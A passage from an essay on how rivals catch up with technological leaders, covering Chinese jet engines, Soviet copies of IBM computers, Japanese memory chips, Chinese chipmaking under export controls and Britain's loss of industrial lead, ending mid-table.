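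The WS-15 is a more ambitious engine, meant to give the J-20 stealth fighter the thrust its designers intended. Work on it began in the late 1990s, and a J-20 first flew with one in early 2022. Kadidal and Narayanan's *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production* reports that an official of the state engine company, AECC, said in a March 2023 speech that the engine was ready for mass production. Almost three years passed before an aircraft with WS-15s appeared in factory primer. The maker published the pictures on 24 January 2026, and Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) describes yellow primer and exhaust nozzles consistent with the new engine. Trud's *Китай направи пробив*, a Bulgarian newspaper article based on a military magazine, dates the first flight of such an aircraft to 27 December 2025. It adds that the last difficulty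 was producing good enough single-crystal blades and turbine discs in quantity. The article is a weak source, but its explanation fits the gap of almost three years.

By late 2026 China was apparently building the WS-15 engine in series. The number built and how long they last are not public. The J-20A, the J-20 version designed for that engine, flew at the Zhuhai rehearsal on 4 December 2026, but *16th Airshow China holds full-scale rehearsal with J-20A, J-35A in spotlight* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, does not name the engine it used. Some J-20As may still have had WS-10s.

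Outside assessments of Chinese engines are cautious. According to the Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military, as quoted in *Pentagon assessment details Chinese advances in sixth-generation fighters* (2025), engine advancement "will likely be gradual". Steve Russell, who runs GE's advanced engine unit, said in September 2025 that Chinese engines were catching up but ran for hundreds of hours between overhauls, against thousands for American ones. He was asking for public money to develop the next American engine, so he had an interest in saying both that China was catching up and that American engines were still better. He put the gap at an "order of magnitude", which is wider than the factor of four in the think-tank study, though his figure is more recent. The gap in service life was still large, but its exact size can't be known without Chinese maintenance records.

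### Airliner engines

The aviation analyst Li Hanming, quoted in Dân trí's *Lo rủi ro từ nước ngoài, Trung Quốc tăng tốc chế tạo* (2026), says military engines fly fewer hours than airline engines, get more frequent maintenance and may burn more fuel. An airline needs an engine that is safe, cheap to run and rarely in the workshop. An advantage in service life therefore matters more in civil aviation, where China is further from having its own engine.

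China's C919 airliner flies with the LEAP-1C, made by a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran. Development of a Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, began in 2007, according to Liu (2026), *China must solve its jet engine puzzle to challenge Airbus, Boeing*. Yu (2026), *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, relays a South China Morning Post report of 30 November 2026 that the engine had passed most of its certification tests and was expected to be approved in 2027 or 2028. Flight trials on the C919 come after that, because a maker that changes a certified airliner's engines must recheck the structure, the wing and the flight controls. Most of the tests so far were on the ground or in altitude simulators. Pictures from 2025 appear to show the engine under the wing of a Y-20 military transport, but AECC has not confirmed any flights, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc sắp đưa động cơ phản lực nội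 địa lên C919*.

Liu gives 2030 as the earliest date for commercial use. The LEAP family entered airline service in 2016, so the lag would be at least 14 years on an engine that took 23 years to develop. AECC aims for its engine to burn 7 percent less fuel than the LEAP-1C, but no airline has tested this.

This dependence hurt China in 2025, when the United States suspended engine exports for some weeks during a trade dispute. The C919's maker had planned to deliver 75 aircraft that year but delivered 15, by Liu's count. The suspension gave Beijing a strong reason to finish the CJ-1000A, even if that engine turns out worse than the one it replaces.

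### The argument from complexity

Mauro and Andrea Gilli used this kind of evidence to argue that the complexity of weapons had grown exponentially since the late nineteenth century, by enough to cancel the help that rivals get from trade and better communications. Their general theory contradicts the common assumption that rising powers gain from being behind. An imitator now needs a far more advanced industrial base before it can start. The know-how is also spread over so many people that no spy can collect it, and hiring one brilliant engineer does little good.

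Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli tested whether rising powers can easily copy advanced weapons by comparing two that each tried to match the most important weapon of its day. Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, the first battleship armed almost entirely with big guns, in December 1906, and Germany commissioned an equivalent, the Nassau, in October 1909. China set out in the 1990s to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, and the Gillis judged in 2019 that it had not yet done so. They regard China as a favorable case for the view that copying is easy, because it had foreign investment, enormous trade and a large espionage effort, yet it still struggled.

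| Copied technology | Leader's date | Follower's date | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-gun battleship | Britain, in service December 1906 | Germany, in service October 1909 | 3 years |
| Nene jet engine | Britain, first run October 1944 | Soviet Union, series production 1948 | 4 years |
| Stealth air-superiority fighter | United States, in service December 2005 | China, in service late 2016 | 11 years |
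| The same fighter with the engine designed for it | United States, in service December 2005 | China, first production flights around January 2026 | 20 years |

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis' article in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (2019), and the Gillis replied there. Horowitz had proposed a different obstacle in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that new ways of fighting spread slowly when they are expensive or force armed services to reorganise, so a state may be able to build a weapon but still fail to adopt it. Both theories can be true, but turbine blades seem to be a clear case of the Gillis' obstacle, since China was willing to pay for the engine and its air force badly wanted it.

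Writing in The Diplomat, the political scientist Robert Farley disputed the comparison between Germany copying the Dreadnought and China copying stealth. He argued that the Dreadnought was an "architectural" innovation, which rearranged existing technologies, while stealth took cutting-edge research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. If so, Germany had the easier task, and the comparison is weak evidence about whether copying has become harder over time. He suggested precision-guided munitions, which China had mastered better than stealth, as a fairer modern equivalent. He also thought that the spread of cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and even nuclear weapons depends on what governments choose to spend money on, because many industrialised states can build them.

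The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that they wanted to explain change over 150 years, not why one innovation is harder to copy than another at the same date. Warships were the most complex weapons in existence in 1906, and Germany matched the best of them within a few years. The Gillis also disputed the labels given to the Dreadnought and the F-22. The Dreadnought's steam turbines dated from 1884 but had reached warships only in the late 1890s, and accurate long-range gunnery was so new that the Royal Navy was still choosing between aiming systems in 1913. The F-22 improved on existing technology. Its F119 engine refined materials introduced in earlier American fighter engines, and its stealth built on the older F-117.

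That reply is only half convincing. If both weapons combined known and new parts, the difference in type can't explain why Germany took three years to copy one and China took more than ten to copy the other. But the reply leaves out a larger difference between the imitators. Germany already made more steel than Britain in 1906, while China in 2000 was about a century behind the United States in output per head, according to the income lags of Comin and colleagues. A country that far behind would probably have been slow to copy anything difficult, in any century.

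Comparisons within a single country avoid most of this problem, and they support the Gillis' argument. China was poorer in 1956 than in 1976, yet it built the VK-1 within a few years and needed more than 30 to build the Spey. It had the maker's drawings and machines for both engines. The Soviet Union is a more doubtful example. Andrea and Mauro Gilli say in the interview with Gady that by the 1970s Soviet methods no longer kept the country level with American technology. Holderness and colleagues, however, rate late Soviet fighter engines as comparable to American ones of the same era, including in reliability and service life, while a former American fighter pilot quoted by FlightGlobal remembers the Soviet engines as much less reliable.

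Farley's point about other weapons also holds. The theory fits engines, where a follower must match the leader's quality in every part, but it fits missiles poorly. A rival that can't build the best fighter may be able to shoot it down with something cheaper. Mauro Gilli accepted that such countermeasures often cost much less than their targets, but added that China was still spending heavily on its own carriers and fighters, which suggests that it did not expect missiles to be enough.

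### What China has fielded since 2019

In 2019 Mauro Gilli said that China's most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and that its engineers could not work out why, after China had invested more than $20 billion over a decade. He and his brother wrote in The Diplomat that no other country had fielded a fighter like the F-22, and that China's J-15 had so little thrust that it had to take off from a carrier with half its fuel or half its missiles.

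Much of that is now out of date. At the end of 2019 Western sources put the number of J-20s at about 50. *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) collects later estimates, which rise to about 300 in service by late 2025, with around 120 built a year. Andreas Rupprecht, who has followed Chinese military aircraft for many years, believes that deliveries had reached about 500 by mid-2026. These figures are rough, and one count had more than 200 in service in late 2022 while another had about 195 in May 2024. Even the lowest plausible total is well above the United States' 185 F-22s, of which 143 are assigned to combat units.

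The American lead in numbers ended partly because the United States stopped building F-22s in 2011. It has since built more than a thousand F-35s, a smaller stealth fighter, many of them for allies, so China has not passed it in stealth aircraft overall. As with nuclear warheads, the follower caught up by one measure after the leader had shifted its effort elsewhere.

The prediction has held up better for engines, though only in part. Gilli and Gilli expected that China would not easily imitate American weapons or erode American superiority "any time soon". The WS-15 reached production about seven years after they wrote, sooner than readers in 2019 would have guessed from the test engines that had exploded. But their claim that copying no longer saves time seems right. The United States took about 22 years from the first contracts for the F-22's engine, the F119, in 1983 to a fighter in service.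 China needed more than 25 years for the WS-15, although it could study what American firms had published and whatever its agents had stolen. If the WS-15 wears out several times faster than the F119, China will need still more time.

The United States has also kept improving its engines. The more powerful F135, which powers the F-35, entered service in 2015, and the Pentagon is providing up to $3.5 billion for GE and Pratt & Whitney to develop prototypes of a successor that can adjust its airflow in flight to save fuel. China flew two designs for a next-generation fighter in late 2024. Their engines will be the next test of whether Chinese engineers can now build engines as advanced as any in the world or are still some two decades behind.

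## Soviet, Japanese and Chinese attempts to catch up in computing

Unlike a jet engine, a computer is nearly worthless to copy twenty years after it was designed. From the 1960s to the 1990s, chipmakers roughly doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years. At that pace, a country that takes seven years to copy a chip ends up with one that has about a tenth as many transistors as the leader's current chips. The Soviet Union, Japan and China each tried to close the gap with American firms, but only Japan fully succeeded, in one kind of chip and for about a decade.

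### The Soviet copies of IBM's computers

The Soviet Union started close behind Britain and the United States. Its first electronic computer that stored its own programs, the MESM, ran in 1951, two years after Britain's first and one year after the earliest American ones. But the Soviet armed forces' M-20 computer did not get a transistor version until late 1964, while the first large American transistor computer had gone on sale in 1958. The Soviet Union made perhaps 3,000 of the two models in about 15 years, while IBM, the largest American computer company, built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963.

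Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, traces this drift to different ideas of what computers were for. Soviet officials wanted them for scientific calculation. American firms that already sold cash registers and adding machines found a far larger market in payrolls and records, where customers kept asking for better printers, more memory and simpler programming. By the mid-1960s Soviet planners also wanted computers for record-keeping, but the Soviet-designed series meant for this work, the Ural-10, was hard to program and probably sold fewer than 1,000 units.

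IBM announced the System/360 in 1964. It was a family of machines of different sizes that all ran the same programs, so a customer could move to a larger one without rewriting anything. IBM had built more than 35,000 by 1970. In December 1967 the Soviet government announced its own family, the Unified System, or ES, also known as Ryad ("row"), and then persuaded its east European allies to join. East Germany was already adapting IBM's design and wanted everyone to use it, while Poland preferred to continue with a British one. The partners chose IBM's design, apparently in 1969. It was proven, and it came with programs that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars.

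| IBM generation | IBM's first deliveries | Soviet-bloc copy | First deliveries of the copy | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 | 1965 | Ryad-1 | 1972 | 7 years |
| System/370 | 1971 | Ryad-2 | 1977–79 | 7 to 8 years, comparing model with model |
| 4300 series | 1979 | ES-1036, the first Ryad-3 | about 1984 | about 5 years |

The last row makes the Soviet Union look faster than it was. The ES-1036 was a small machine, American analysts only suspected that it followed the 4300 series, and IBM had been delivering a more powerful generation since 1981. The Soviet Union also delivered its first machines well before they worked properly. The Minsk factory took back its first small batch of Ryad-1 machines within two months to redesign them, and the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* describes the project as at least three years behind schedule. Ryad-2 computers that left the factory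 in late 1979 still lacked virtual memory, which lets a program use disk storage as if it were main memory. IBM had offered it on the System/370 since 1972.

### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) puts the Soviet lag in mainframes at seven to eight years, measured by date of first delivery. It adds about four years to allow for quantity, quality and cost. In a technology that improves twofold every two years, those four years widen the gap from about 13-fold to about 54-fold.

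The analysts estimated that Soviet lags in other products were three to five years for memory chips, four to six for microprocessors and small computers, and about ten for magnetic disks. They expected no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first American one. Another CIA paper put the level of computer use in Soviet industry and the armed forces roughly ten years behind. A National Intelligence Estimate, summarised in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, placed Soviet military technology about five years behind the West in general, but as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing.

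The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) put the Soviet lag at about seven years in the mid-1970s. It forecast that the lag would grow to some 15 years in the late 1980s, when the Soviet bloc would be using machines like Western ones of the early 1970s. This forecast probably overstated the lag. Goodman and other experts who met in November 1986 judged that Soviet computing was five to ten years behind or more, and would still be five to ten years behind in 1995, according to the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987).

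So the lag grew from two years to about seven before the Soviet Union began to copy IBM in earnest, and copying then kept it at roughly that level. Critics of the decision argue that it ended promising Soviet designs such as the BESM-6, a scientific computer of the mid-1960s. But the BESM-6 was much less powerful than the best American machine of its day, and Soviet factories made only about 150 of them in 12 years. The Ural-10 had done no better in its own market. Copying probably gave ordinary Soviet users better computers than they would otherwise have had, but made it almost impossible to overtake IBM.

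### Why copying did not close the gap

Soviet engineers could copy IBM's design but could not make its parts. They based the circuits of the first Ryad computers on the 7400 series from the American company Texas Instruments, and their circuit diagrams were at first identical to the American ones. But production problems forced them to add a transistor to each circuit to make it fast enough. American factories solved the same problem by putting gold into precisely chosen parts of the chip, which required equipment the Soviet Union apparently lacked.

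This change spread to other parts of the computer. IBM's microcode, the lowest layer of instructions, which controls the circuits step by step, depended on the timing of IBM's own circuits. Some evidence suggests that Soviet engineers tried to use it unchanged, which may be why the first machines failed. They then had to write their own. IBM's operating systems were easy to get, but adapting them took about as long as IBM had taken to write them. The work was tedious, and managers struggled to motivate young programmers to do it. Many commands stayed in English, so some operators worked with a dictionary.

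Published Western research could also mislead a follower. Soviet designers built the ES-1050 with 12-layer circuit boards, which American engineers had praised in print. American firms had since found such boards very hard to make without faults and typically used no more than four layers. The 1980 CIA study suggests that the Soviet designers missed this change. For long periods after installation, some ES-1050s barely worked.

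Low output made the Soviet chip problem worse. Makers outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that the Soviet figure was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. American manufacturers credited much of their progress to high volume, because making millions of chips soon showed them which steps ruined chips. Soviet factories made too few chips to learn as quickly.

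Factories bought from abroad ran into similar trouble. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a complete plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, a rugged type of computer memory. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months. The equipment was sound, but poor Soviet metals held back production. The Japanese firm had stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

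Theft helped the Soviet Union with particular problems. According to Time, KGB agents evidently took an IBM 360 out of West Germany in the late 1960s. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes an official Soviet shopping list that assigned the KGB to get documents on IBM's 370 models and named a memory-chip tester made by Fairchild, an American company. Soviet agents obtained the tester, and engineers copied its design, saving several hundred person-years of work. The Soviet bloc also acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western chip-making equipment between the early 1970s and early 1980s. The Pentagon published the report to win support for tighter export controls, so it had reason to stress these gains, but it still concluded that the Soviet Union had to follow the direction set by the West. By 1986 the experts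 at the CIA's conference thought that dense chips were now so hard to reverse-engineer that a crash programme to acquire and copy them was of limited value.

Soviet computer users had little power to demand better equipment or service, because planners chose each factory's customers and an unhappy customer could not go elsewhere. A factory manager's most important target was the number of processors built, and disk drives and printers counted for less. Exceeding that target could raise the next year's, so managers had reason not to. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. Goodman cites an institute in Uzbekistan that had run an ES-1020 computer for three years in a room without air conditioning. The computer overheated, and staff used it for three hours a day against a norm of 15.

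### Japan and memory chips

Goodman noted in 1979 that the most successful makers of IBM-compatible computers were Japanese. Fujitsu and Hitachi sold machines that ran IBM's programs, and by then Fujitsu had passed IBM in sales within Japan. In 1982 the FBI caught employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric buying stolen IBM documents. Unlike Soviet factories, though, the Japanese companies had to win customers who could buy from IBM instead.

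Japan caught up most completely in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold data while a computer is working. The American firm Intel made the first commercially successful DRAM in 1970. DRAMs are a standard product, so buyers can replace one maker's chip with another's and will choose by price and reliability. The most important number for a factory is therefore its yield, the share of its chips that work, because a silicon wafer costs about the same to process whether half or all of its chips are good.

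From 1976 to 1980 the Japanese government and five companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, ran a joint project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology for putting hundreds of thousands of transistors on a chip. It cost about 74 billion yen, of which the government paid roughly 40 percent. The companies shared a laboratory for basic problems, especially in manufacturing equipment, but they remained rivals and did most of the development in their own laboratories. The project gave early orders and advice to Nikon and Canon, camera makers that were learning to build chip-making machines.

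The project often gets too much credit. By the end of 1979, before the project ended, Japanese firms already had about 40 percent of the market for 16-kilobit DRAMs. American firms had cut investment in the 1975 recession and could not meet demand when it recovered. Japanese firms had kept investing, and most were divisions of large groups with banks willing to wait for returns. The project probably helped more with the next generations of chips. Japanese firms took about 70 percent of 64-kilobit sales in the early 1980s and a larger share of 256-kilobit sales.

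The quality of Japanese chips won over buyers who might have preferred an American supplier. In March 1980 the American company Hewlett-Packard reported on 16-kilobit chips from three American and three Japanese firms. No Japanese firm's chips had a failure rate above 0.02 percent in their first 1,000 hours of use, while the worst American firm's rate was more than ten times that. Estimates from the mid-1980s put good Japanese yields (the share of chips that work) at 70 to 80 percent and good American yields at 50 to 60 percent. If wafers cost the same, a factory with a 75 percent yield makes each working chip for about a quarter less than one with a 55 percent yield.

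Intel gave up DRAMs in 1985, as did most other American makers around that time. In September 1986 the United States and Japan signed a trade agreement. Japan promised to stop its firms from selling chips below cost, and a side letter set an expectation that foreign firms would have 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. The United States decided in 1987 that Japan was not keeping the agreement and put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Foreign firms reached 20 percent of the Japanese market in late 1992.

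The agreement did little to revive American DRAM production. Prices rose, which hurt American computer makers and raised Japanese profits. The agreement also helped Samsung, a South Korean firm that had entered the business in 1983 with designs licensed from Micron, a small American maker. By the early 1990s Samsung was the world's largest DRAM producer, so Japan's lead in memory had lasted about a decade.

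### The American recovery

Japanese firms passed American ones in total chip sales in 1986. American firms regained the lead in 1993, mostly by selling different kinds of chips. Intel focused on microprocessors, and from 1985 it licensed its new 386 processor to other manufacturers less freely than earlier ones. Personal computers ran programs written for Intel's processors, so a rival with a better factory could not simply offer a cheaper equivalent. Other American firms concentrated on designing specialised chips, where understanding the customer's problem mattered more than manufacturing yield.

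American factories improved too. In 1987 a group of American chipmakers set up Sematech, a research consortium that received about $100 million a year from the Defense Department and concentrated on manufacturing equipment. Its effect is hard to separate from the growth of the personal-computer market and the collapse of Japanese share prices after 1989, which made Japanese firms more cautious about investing. Sematech failed to save GCA, the American firm that had pioneered the type of lithography machine that Nikon and Canon then sold more successfully. GCA closed in 1993. The United States regained the lead in chip revenue but not in most memory chips or in lithography.

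### What lithography machines do

China's attempt to catch up depends largely on lithography. To make a chip, a factory coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, and through lenses that shrink the pattern onto the film. The factory develops the film, etches the pattern into the wafer and repeats the cycle dozens of times with other masks to build the layers of a modern chip.

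The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The smallest half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines, is

R = k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lenses gather, and k depends on the process and can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep-ultraviolet machines use light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and have an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, for a limit of about 10.

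A factory without EUV can still make finer patterns by splitting one layer between several masks and exposing the wafer repeatedly. Each extra step costs money, takes time and adds a chance of misaligning the pattern, which lowers the yield. Firms label each manufacturing generation with a name such as "7 nanometres", which no longer matches the size of any part of the chip.

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. The machines make EUV light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser, and steer it with mirrors in a vacuum because glass lenses and air absorb it. ASML delivered its first research machines in 2006, but chips made with EUV did not go on sale in volume until 2019.

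### Chinese chip-making under export controls

In 2018 the United States briefly banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, which nearly put it out of business. In 2019 the Dutch government began keeping ASML's EUV machines out of China. In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from making processors for Huawei, China's largest telecommunications company.

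On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its export controls from individual Chinese companies to the whole country. Sellers need a licence, which officials normally refuse, to send China the most powerful AI chips or equipment for factories that make advanced chips. These include factories that make advanced memory or processors of the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or newer. Americans also need a licence to help such factories. Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own equipment in 2023, including ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, and in December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use. The United States has since relaxed some limits on AI chips. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to China.

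SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, began volume production at 14 nanometres in late 2019, about four years after TSMC's equivalent. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found that SMIC had made a 7-nanometre chip for mining cryptocurrency without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. In December 2025 TechInsights reported that SMIC had made the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 with a newer process, which it described as close to 5 nanometres but less dense than TSMC's.

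Huawei's Mate 40 phone of October 2020 had a 5-nanometre chip from TSMC. After losing TSMC as a supplier, Huawei took five years to put a Chinese-made chip of roughly that class in a phone.

| Measure | Leader's date | China's date | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 7-nanometre chip in production | TSMC, 2018 | SMIC, about 2021 | 3 years |
| 7-nanometre processor in a mass-market phone | September 2018 | August 2023 | 5 years |
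| Roughly 5-nanometre processor in a phone | October 2020 | November 2025 | 5 years |
| Chips made with EUV in volume | 2019 | Chinese government target of 2028 for working chips | at least 9 years |

The dates in the table suggest that in late 2026 China was about five years behind in finished phone processors. It was already seven years behind in EUV, and will fall at least nine years behind if it does no better than its target. Estimates from people in the industry vary more widely. In December 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said in June 2025 that Huawei's best chips were one generation behind American ones. Fouquet was talking about making the most advanced chips, while Ren was talking about products that Huawei could improve by connecting many of them together. Both also had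 commercial reasons for their answers, since ASML sells machines that are hard to replace and Huawei wants customers to trust its chips.

China is further behind the leading chipmakers in yield and cost than in the dates when it began making each generation of chip. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for its 7- and 5-nanometre processes, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later the newspaper put the yield of Huawei's newest AI chips at about 40 percent, double the earlier rate. SMIC does not publish these figures, so they are rough. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

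China is much closer in memory. In late 2022 TechInsights found a 232-layer storage chip from the Chinese firm YMTC in a product already on sale, before foreign rivals had shipped an equivalent. Storage chips gain capacity by adding layers, so they depend less on the most advanced lithography. In DRAM, the Chinese firm CXMT was about three years behind in early 2025.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. Its engineers included former ASML employees, who had worked from the design of ASML's machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for that was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed 13 years to get from research machines to volume production. China could be faster because it knows the method works and may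 have experienced staff, but it has to find or build its own suppliers of mirrors and lasers. The history of jet engines suggests it will take years to get from a prototype to a machine that runs reliably all day.

### Suppliers, rivals and customers

Japan aimed at future products. Its VLSI project prepared for the chips of the 1980s while American firms were selling those of the 1970s, so Japanese firms had a chance to start each new generation on equal terms. The Soviet Union chose to copy the System/360 a year or two before IBM replaced it. China has used both approaches. SMIC has followed TSMC's generations in order, while YMTC went straight to a new way of stacking storage.

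Japanese firms could also buy almost any American chipmaking machine while Nikon and Canon learned to make replacements. Soviet firms lacked both this access and good domestic materials. China had access similar to Japan's until about 2019 and has been losing it since, though it is still far better supplied than the Soviet Union was. Chinese firms bought so many of the deep-ultraviolet machines still available to them that China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Those machines will make chips for many years, but they need ASML's spare parts and service, which governments can restrict.

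The strongest argument against the export controls is that they helped Chinese toolmakers. Before 2019, a Chinese chip factory had little reason to risk its yield on a local machine when it could buy a proven one abroad. The controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers who had no alternative and would help them find faults. The argument for the controls is that Chinese firms were already trying to replace foreign suppliers, under state plans from 2014 and 2015, and would have done so faster with ASML's best machines to study and use. The controls have clearly set China back several years in advanced processors. Both effects on toolmaking are real, however, and the net effect will be clear only when Chinese toolmakers sell machines that factories would choose even if they could buy foreign ones.

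A protected market is not enough on its own, since captive customers did not make Soviet computers better. Chinese chip buyers, unlike Soviet ones, have rivals. Huawei's phones compete with Apple's and those of several Chinese firms, so Huawei loses sales if SMIC's chips are slow or drain the battery. Most Japanese chipmakers faced similar pressure because they used their own chips in the computers or televisions they made. State money has weakened this pressure in places. HSMC, a chip factory in Wuhan with a planned cost of nearly $20 billion, collapsed in 2020 without producing anything.

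China also has an advantage that the Soviet Union and Japan lacked, because transistor density now grows more slowly. When density doubled every two years, a five-year lag meant a nearly sixfold gap. By TSMC's own figures, density only about doubled over the two generations after 5 nanometres, which took about five years. A follower with plenty of space and electricity can make up much of that difference by using more chips. In 2025 Huawei introduced a system that linked 384 of its AI chips and outperformed Nvidia's 72-chip system, while using about four times as much power.

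## How Britain lost its industrial lead

Britain led in most of industry, not just in a single product such as the bomb or the jet engine. Around 1860 it had little more than 2 percent of the world's people but produced about half of the world's iron and coal and spun nearly half of its raw cotton. By 1913 the United States and Germany each made more steel, and more manufactured goods in total, than Britain. Historians agree on that outline, but they date the end of the lead anywhere from before 1870 to the 1960s because they measure different things.

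### Shares of world manufacturing

The most widely quoted figures come from Paul Bairoch, an economic historian at the University of Geneva, who in 1982 estimated each country's share of world manufacturing back to 1750. He counted handicrafts, such as cloth woven by families in Bengal, as well as factory output. Many textbooks use his estimates, and Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* has the same figures for five of the years below.

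| Share of world manufacturing (%) | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| France | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 29.8 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
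| India | 24.5 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

China manufactured more than Britain until about 1860. By straight-line interpolation between the dates in the table, the United States overtook Britain in about 1892 and Germany did in about 1911. On these figures, Britain was the world's largest manufacturer for little more than 30 years, though it was Europe's largest for about a century.

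Nobody counted output in 1750, so Bairoch worked from estimates of population and of how much cloth, metal and other goods people used. These estimates are very rough for China and India. The date at which Britain passed China is less uncertain than the estimates, because both countries' shares were changing quickly. If Bairoch's figures for China are a tenth too high or too low, the date moves by only three or four years.

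The choice of what to count matters more. Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization* has another series, drawn from a 1945 League of Nations study. It puts Britain's share of world manufacturing in 1870 at 31.8 percent and the United States' at 23.3 percent, whereas Bairoch's figures imply about 21 and 11 percent. The League mostly counted factory goods, which left out much of what Asia made by hand. By 1913 factories had replaced so many hand workers that the two series nearly agree, with Britain at 14.0 percent in the League's and 13.6 percent in Bairoch's. The League's figures imply that the United States passed Britain in the early 1880s, about ten years earlier than in Bairoch's.

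### Output per head and per worker

By 1900 the United States had far more people than Britain, so it could make more in total while making less per person. Bairoch also estimated industrial output per head, which Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* reprints with Britain in 1900 set at 100. In 1750 Britain stood at 10 and Belgium and France at 9, a difference too small to trust. By 1800 Britain was clearly ahead, at 16 against Belgium's 10. In 1900 it still led the United States, at 69, and Germany, at 52. By 1913 the United States had passed Britain, 126 to 115, but Germany was still behind at 85. By this measure Britain led the United States for at least 100 years and Germany for at least 110.

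According to the economic historian Angus Maddison's standard estimates, American output per head across the whole economy was about three quarters of Britain's in 1870 and passed Britain's soon after 1900. More recent reconstructions suggest that the United States overtook Britain earlier.

*Openness And Britain's Productivity Performance, 1870-1990* (Broadberry, 2001) compares output per worker in America and Germany with that in Britain, sector by sector. The figures in the table are percentages of British output per worker in the same year and sector.

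| Year (approximate) | American industry | American economy | German industry | German economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 154 | 90 | 86 | 60 |
| 1890 | 165 | 94 | 93 | 61 |
| 1910 | 194 | 118 | 122 | 76 |
| 1929 | 223 | 139 | 102 | 74 |
| 1950 | 244 | 167 | 96 | 74 |
| 1973 | 215 | 152 | 129 | 114 |
| 1990 | 163 | 133 | 117 | 125 |

In 1870, when Britain was the leading industrial power by almost any other measure, an American industrial worker produced about 50% more than a British one. Broadberry extended his manufacturing estimates backwards and found the United States well ahead even in the first half of the nineteenth century. Britain may therefore never have led the United States in manufacturing output per worker. Estimates that early depend on multiplying long series of growth rates, so small errors accumulate, but the gap in 1870 is too large for such errors to explain.

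The American economy as a whole was still less productive than Britain's in 1870 because half of American workers were on farms, compared with 22 percent of British workers, and farm workers produced much less value than other workers. A rough calculation from Broadberry's figures suggests that if American workers had been divided among farms, industry and services as British workers were, American output per worker would have been about 15 to 25 percent above Britain's instead of 10 percent below it. The United States passed Britain in the mid-1890s, as American workers left farming.

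The date Germany overtook Britain depends on the measure. Germany passed Britain in total manufacturing output in 1911, but did not pass it in output per worker across the whole economy until about 1965. In industrial output per worker, Germany passed Britain before the First World War, fell behind after it, and passed Britain again after the Second.

### Steel

Henry Bessemer, an English inventor, patented the first cheap way to make steel in bulk in 1856. The United States passed Britain in steel output in 1886 and Germany did so in 1893. In 1913 American mills made about 32 million tonnes, German mills 18 million and British mills 8 million.

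Germany owed part of its success to another British invention. Bessemer's process could not use iron ore that contained phosphorus, as most German ore did. In 1878 Sidney Gilchrist Thomas, a London court clerk, and his cousin Percy Gilchrist found that lining the furnace with a different material removed the phosphorus. German steelmakers bought licences within a year, and the huge ore fields of Lorraine, which Germany had taken from France in 1871, became usable. Britain had good ore without phosphorus, so it had less reason to change.

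The number of years for which Britain led depends on the measure:

| Measure | Britain took the lead | Britain lost the lead | Length |
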